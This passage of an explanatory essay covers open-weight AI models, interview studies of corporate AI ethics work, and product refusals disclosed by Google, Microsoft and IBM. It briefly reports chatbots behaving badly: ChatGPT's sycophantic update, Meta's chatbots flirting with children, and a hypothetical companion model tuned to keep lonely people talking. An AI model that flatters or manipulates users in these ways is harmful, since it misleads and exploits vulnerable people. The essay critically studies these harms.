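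Defenders can use open models for the same tasks as attackers. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their models with the strongest hacking skills, which is a sensible precaution but may exclude a volunteer who maintains a small piece of free software. Moonshot argues that open access would help people check old code that rarely gets a security review. Open models can also be cheaper. On tasks that both models solved reliably, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and estimated $0.28 for DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

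It is less clear whether attackers or defenders benefit more. David Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more in the short term, because automated defences are not yet reliable enough. Defenders also have to install a fix on every computer, because an attacker needs only one that was missed. In the longer term, the balance could shift if developers use these models to find flaws before releasing their software.

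Open weights have a more straightforward advantage for private use, because an organisation can run the model on its own computers. A hospital can use one to summarise patients' records without sending them to an AI company, and a law firm or a newspaper with confidential sources could do the same. The hospital still has to protect its computers and check the summaries, but it does not have to trust a supplier's promises about data use.

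Open weights also make a customer independent of one supplier's product goals. A counselling charity that ran its own open-weight model would not have had it changed overnight, as happened with ChatGPT's sycophantic update. It could have tested each new version with its own staff and rejected any that was too sycophantic. But it would also have had to find and correct faults without the supplier's help, and a small charity might easily keep using an old model that responds badly to suicidal callers.

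### Harm from products and misuse by strangers

The protections that OpenAI and Moonshot tested were designed to stop outsiders from misusing a model. Both companies want to prevent this, since a criminal who uses a model to break into a hospital's computers brings its developer lawsuits and bad publicity. Open release removes safeguards that the developer would willingly use against such misuse, such as monitoring for attacks and closing accounts, and data filtering can replace only some of them.

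When a company's product harms its users, the company may be earning money from the behaviour that causes the harm. Removing every text about hacking from the training data would not have made ChatGPT less flattering or stopped Meta's chatbots from flirting with children. Openness can help more in these cases, because users can switch to a product built for a different goal and outsiders can test the company's claims. But users can switch only if they recognise the harm, which is difficult for someone who has come to rely on a chatbot's approval.

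Open weights also let other companies build products that serve their own goals. OpenAI could enforce its ban on adult content against developers because it hosted the models they used. If a company selling AI companions fine-tuned gpt-oss to keep lonely people talking, OpenAI could not withdraw the model or see the conversations. OpenAI's worst-case tests would not have revealed this risk either, because they covered only biology and hacking.

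## What ethics staff report across companies, and which refusals are disclosed

Most of the cases above became public because something went wrong, so they probably make ethics reviewers look less effective than they are. Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) interviewed 17 people who handled ethics at large technology companies and wrote in *Owning Ethics*, "Companies rarely speak of products they chose not to launch." They argue that this silence also harms the companies, which learn from each other's scandals but not from each other's good decisions.

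Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, searched a public database of 2,109 AI incidents and controversies for systems that organisations had abandoned. They found 91, of which 77 were already in use when abandoned. Only about 5 per cent were still proposals. Companies may drop proposals far more often than this suggests, because the database relies on public reports, which rarely cover products that were never built.

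The public record can make very different ethics reviewers look alike. Suppose reviewers at one company stop 40 of 100 harmful plans, the company publicises 2 of those refusals, and 6 of the 60 plans that go ahead cause scandals. At another company, reviewers stop only 2 of 100 harmful plans, the company publicises both refusals, and 6 of the other 98 plans cause scandals. Outsiders see two refusals and six scandals at each company, although the first company's reviewers stopped 20 times as many plans.

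Chappidi and Singh list many ordinary reasons why companies cancel products, such as poor data, high costs and customers who did not want the system, so ethics reviewers do not deserve credit for every cancellation. Interviews with ethics staff and the refusals companies have disclosed give some idea of what reviewers achieve out of public view.

### Persuading one team at a time

For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies, and observed about 40 hours of talks, conferences and webinars. They had contacted more than 150 people, but many declined because of confidentiality agreements or advice from their employers' lawyers. Those who agreed may have been unusually frustrated or free to speak.

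Most of the ethics staff found product teams friendly. But they lacked the authority to require changes, a budget, and a formal review early in development, so they had to win over each team separately. One looked for the person with the most influence on a team before presenting any results. Another avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offered to help the team make a better product.

The outcome therefore depended heavily on personalities. Ethics staff worked closely with interested teams and sometimes gave up on indifferent ones, which may have needed their help more. A director at one large company told Ali and colleagues that he had never needed to consult its fairness team. He said ethical problems rarely surfaced because the company was well managed. Academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

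### How policies and daily work drift apart

Sociologists call it decoupling when an organisation adopts a policy that its daily work does not follow. For example, a company might promise that its products will treat racial groups fairly, but its engineers might never test for bias, or might run the tests and launch the product whatever the results. Unlike ethics washing, decoupling can happen even if everyone involved is sincere. Ali and colleagues describe three features of technology companies that encourage it.

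**Launch deadlines.** Executives set launch dates partly to exceed investors' expectations. Product teams often consulted ethics staff only after training a model, when collecting better data would have meant missing the launch date. Earlier, the same advice could have shaped the model's design. A team can therefore hold the review that the policy requires and have no time to act on the findings.

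**Metrics.** Many companies choose a "North Star" metric, a number such as revenue or monthly users that every team tries to raise. Ethics staff struggled to find comparable numbers for harm. One intern at a company that depended on engagement had to look for evidence that slowing users down would save more money than it cost. He never saw evidence that strong while he was there, so the company carried on as before.

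Companies often reorganise their teams as projects change. The same intern had three managers in three months and could not find out what earlier colleagues had tried. Reorganisations especially harm ethics staff who rely on personal relationships, because a helpful product manager may move to another team. A formal requirement to hold a review would be more likely to survive a reorganisation.

Speaking up could also be risky. One man who had started his company's AI ethics work left because he expected he would eventually have to become a whistleblower without protection.

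### Measuring a problem and fixing it

Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, asked more directly whether ethics work changed products. Between February and July 2023 they interviewed 26 engineers, managers, researchers and other staff who had worked on AI ethics at eight companies. Half worked for social media companies and half for companies that sell software to businesses.

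These staff had much more control over measuring problems than over fixing them. Measuring a problem seldom interferes with a product team's plans, but fixing it may delay the launch or remove a popular feature. One ethics team persuaded its company to add a fairness measure to the software that runs its A/B tests, but a team member said that getting colleagues to act on the results was a different matter. At a company that already had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures, another participant joined a major project three months before launch and was told that the findings would make no difference.

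Some advice changed products. Before the launch of a generative AI product, ethics staff wanted to restrict certain sensitive requests and answers. The product team refused to limit a feature it considered important for sales but accepted stricter limits elsewhere.

Ahlawat and colleagues call the general result "minimum viable ethics", after the minimum viable product, the most basic version a company is willing to release. Ethics staff could get that minimum by arguing that a change would satisfy the law, improve the product or end a public crisis. Legal arguments worked best. One participant said a single lawyer could override any amount of disagreement from executives by calling something a legal requirement.

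Interviews like these measure how much influence people think they have. Many participants admitted they knew little about how product teams reached their final decisions, so they could have overlooked some of their successes or taken credit for changes the teams would have made anyway.

### What later studies add

Ethics staff often said that product managers had the power to decide. The product managers whom Smith and colleagues interviewed disagreed, saying they mostly upheld standards set by senior leaders. Some assumed that another team had already dealt with a product's ethics. A problem can easily go unfixed if ethics staff are waiting for a product manager to act while the product manager believes the ethics staff have already approved the product.

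In the accompanying survey, 77 per cent of respondents said it was unclear what responsible use of AI looked like, while 37 per cent complained of a lack of incentives. Clearer instructions might therefore help even if incentives stayed the same. Respondents whose employers had a generative AI policy had about 14 times the odds of testing a model by attacking it. For example, if 5 per cent of respondents without a policy ran such tests, just over 40 per cent of those with one would. But this does not show that the policies caused the testing, since a careful company is likely to have both.

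*I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) relied less on self-reports. The researchers sat in on governance and project meetings at one technology organisation and talked to its staff. They had planned to improve its templates, checklists and audits, but found that getting practitioners to engage with them at all was the bigger problem. Other organisations may differ, but better paperwork will not help much where staff believe it does not apply to them.

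The broadest evidence comes from *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 studies published up to August 2025. It found progress from before 2023, when ethics work often depended on a few volunteers, to more recent studies that describe specialised jobs, regular fairness tests and standard documents. Yet more than 120 of the studies reported that companies gave this work a lower priority than the rest of AI development.

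That figure is a share of papers, so it does not mean that three quarters of companies neglect ethics. The studies also share many weaknesses. Interviews were the main method in 106 of them, and only two included controlled experiments. Several of the reviewers work for Microsoft, although their conclusions are not favorable to the industry. Few of the studies concerned generative AI, and Deng and colleagues call for research inside OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. The interview evidence is therefore thinnest for some of the companies where it would be most useful.

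### Refusals at Google, Microsoft and IBM

In 2021 the ethics chiefs of three companies told Reuters about products and contracts that their internal committees had refused or restricted. Euronews' *Voice mimicry and mind control* (2021) reproduces the Reuters report.

In September 2020 a financial firm asked Google's cloud division for AI to help it decide whom to lend to. Google expected lenders to spend billions a year on such tools and hoped to get into the business early. But a committee of about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers feared that the system would learn from past discrimination. In October the committee voted unanimously against the project and ruled out all deals involving creditworthiness until the company could resolve these concerns.

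A more senior Google committee of executives and engineers held back new services that read emotions from faces, partly because people in different cultures associate facial expressions with different feelings. This committee was separate from the outside council that Google dissolved in 2019.

Microsoft developed software that could copy a person's voice from a short recording. It could help people who had lost their speech, but also anyone who wanted to fake a politician's words. After more than two years of debate, an internal panel allowed a full release in February 2021, on condition that Microsoft verified the speaker's consent and that specially trained staff approved each purchase. In 2022 Microsoft announced that it would retire features that supposedly detected emotions in faces. It gave existing customers a year to stop using them, and made an exception for an app that describes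 the world to blind people.

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, IBM's committee of about 20 department leaders declined a client's request for facial recognition that could spot fevers and face coverings. The committee decided that manual checks would be enough and would intrude less on people's privacy.

| Restriction | What it cost the company | What happened later | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
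| Google: no AI for lending decisions | A possible early place in a large market | Unclear | Very little, as the client is unnamed |
| Google: no new emotion-reading services | Unknown sales | Unclear | Whether Google sells such a service |
| Microsoft: limits on copied voices | Over two years' delay and some sales | Customers still had to apply for access in 2025 | The published conditions, but not how strictly staff apply them |
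| Microsoft: no emotion detection in faces | Part of an existing service | Retired, with the exception for blind users | Whether the feature is on sale |
| IBM: no fever and face-covering detection | One custom project | IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition in 2020 | Very little, as the client is unnamed |

None of the companies told Reuters how much revenue it had given up. Google's estimate of the lending market covers what all suppliers might earn, so it can't be used to work out Google's own loss. The Reuters report mentions no independent check of the committees' records. The companies had a reason to publicise restraint in 2021, when the European Union was preparing its AI law and they wanted flexible rules.

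IBM's later conduct shows how much the wording of a restriction matters. In 2023 The Verge reported that IBM had signed a roughly $70 million contract for a British government biometrics system that would include facial recognition. IBM said this was consistent with its 2020 promise because the system was neither general-purpose nor for mass surveillance. That may be true, but the contract would have surprised people who remembered only that IBM had given up facial recognition.

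The committees whose decisions Reuters called vetoes consisted largely of managers, so the companies were mostly restraining themselves. Reuters' reporting does not show that any committee could have stopped a launch that the chief executive was determined to make.

### Does review fail unless product goals change?

One ethics worker told Ali and colleagues he was advised early on that if he could ever get the chief executive to make ethics or fairness one of the company's North Star metrics, it "would have just changed everything".

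The reasoning is that managers judge product teams by launches, users or revenue, so anyone who accepts a fix that significantly hurts those results damages their own prospects. A reviewer can point out a product's harm but doesn't control the budget or the launch date. The team will therefore adopt fixes that barely affect its results and refuse the rest, as in the launch arithmetic at the start. On this view, hiring more reviewers achieves little until the company rewards the team for preventing harm.

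The interviews support much of this reasoning, but a new goal would also create problems. When ethics staff introduced fairness tests, engineers asked whether they had to score 80 or 85 per cent, and often nobody could give a principled answer. A team can also meet its target while neglecting whatever the target leaves out. Deng and colleagues cite studies in which companies made good documentation part of some employees' performance targets. This motivated those employees to keep documenting their work, but better documentation does not necessarily make a product safer.

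Google's lending decision is the best evidence that ethics review can succeed without a change in the company's goals. The cloud division still wanted to enter the market, but the committee had the authority to refuse the deal and did so before anyone had built the product. The ethics staff in the interviews usually lacked both advantages.

But the refusal was also relatively easy, because the product had no users, discrimination in lending carries legal risks, and Google still hoped to develop credit products once research on bias had improved. Axon likewise accepted its board's advice on facial recognition when it had no such product ready to sell. Microsoft's withdrawal of emotion detection is a harder test because customers were already using it, though it was probably a minor part of Microsoft's business. These cases show that review can work even when a company's goals don't change,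 but not that it can stop a company's most profitable product.

Another reply is that ethics often serves the goals a company already has. Lawsuits and scandals are expensive, and customers dislike products that insult them or make things up. This is why arguments about law, quality and crises worked for the staff Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed. But one of them, a product manager, said that if fairness conflicted strongly with a product's success and there was no near-term legal risk, there was "virtually no way to get that work on the road today".

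Harm to small groups was particularly easy to neglect. An engineer wanted to promote better local civic content, but the product team doubted that such a small part of the platform would affect its main targets. At another company, an ethics team had to switch from work on explaining AI decisions to legal compliance, and one member felt the team now served the business rather than the people who would use the products. Concern about reputation and legal risk can therefore protect users from harm that a court or newspaper is likely to notice, but it is less useful against a slow harm such as dependence on a chatbot, which may look like success in the usage figures for a long time.

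Binding outside rules can make such harm expensive for all competitors at once. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, told Reuters that companies asked to give up profits for the good of society reply, "What about our shareholders and our competitors?" A law addresses both concerns. Deng and colleagues found that even the prospect of regulation had led companies to create and fund ethics jobs.

Laws can produce decoupling too. Studies in finance, recruitment and healthcare, where privacy or discrimination laws already applied, found that organisations often formally required fairness testing but rarely assigned qualified people to do it. Deng and colleagues call this danger "symbolic compliance" and compare it with American employment law, where vague rules against discrimination led firms to set up procedures that courts came to accept as evidence of good conduct, even where little had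 changed.

Since February 2025 the European Union has prohibited AI that infers people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Google and Microsoft could reverse their own restrictions on emotion recognition, but they would still be bound by the EU ban.

Legislators cannot write a specific ban for every harmful design. For designs that no ban covers, Deng and colleagues suggest requiring companies to justify the trade-offs they make and show how they acted on the risks they found. A regulator with those records could compare what the reviewers asked for with what the company launched.
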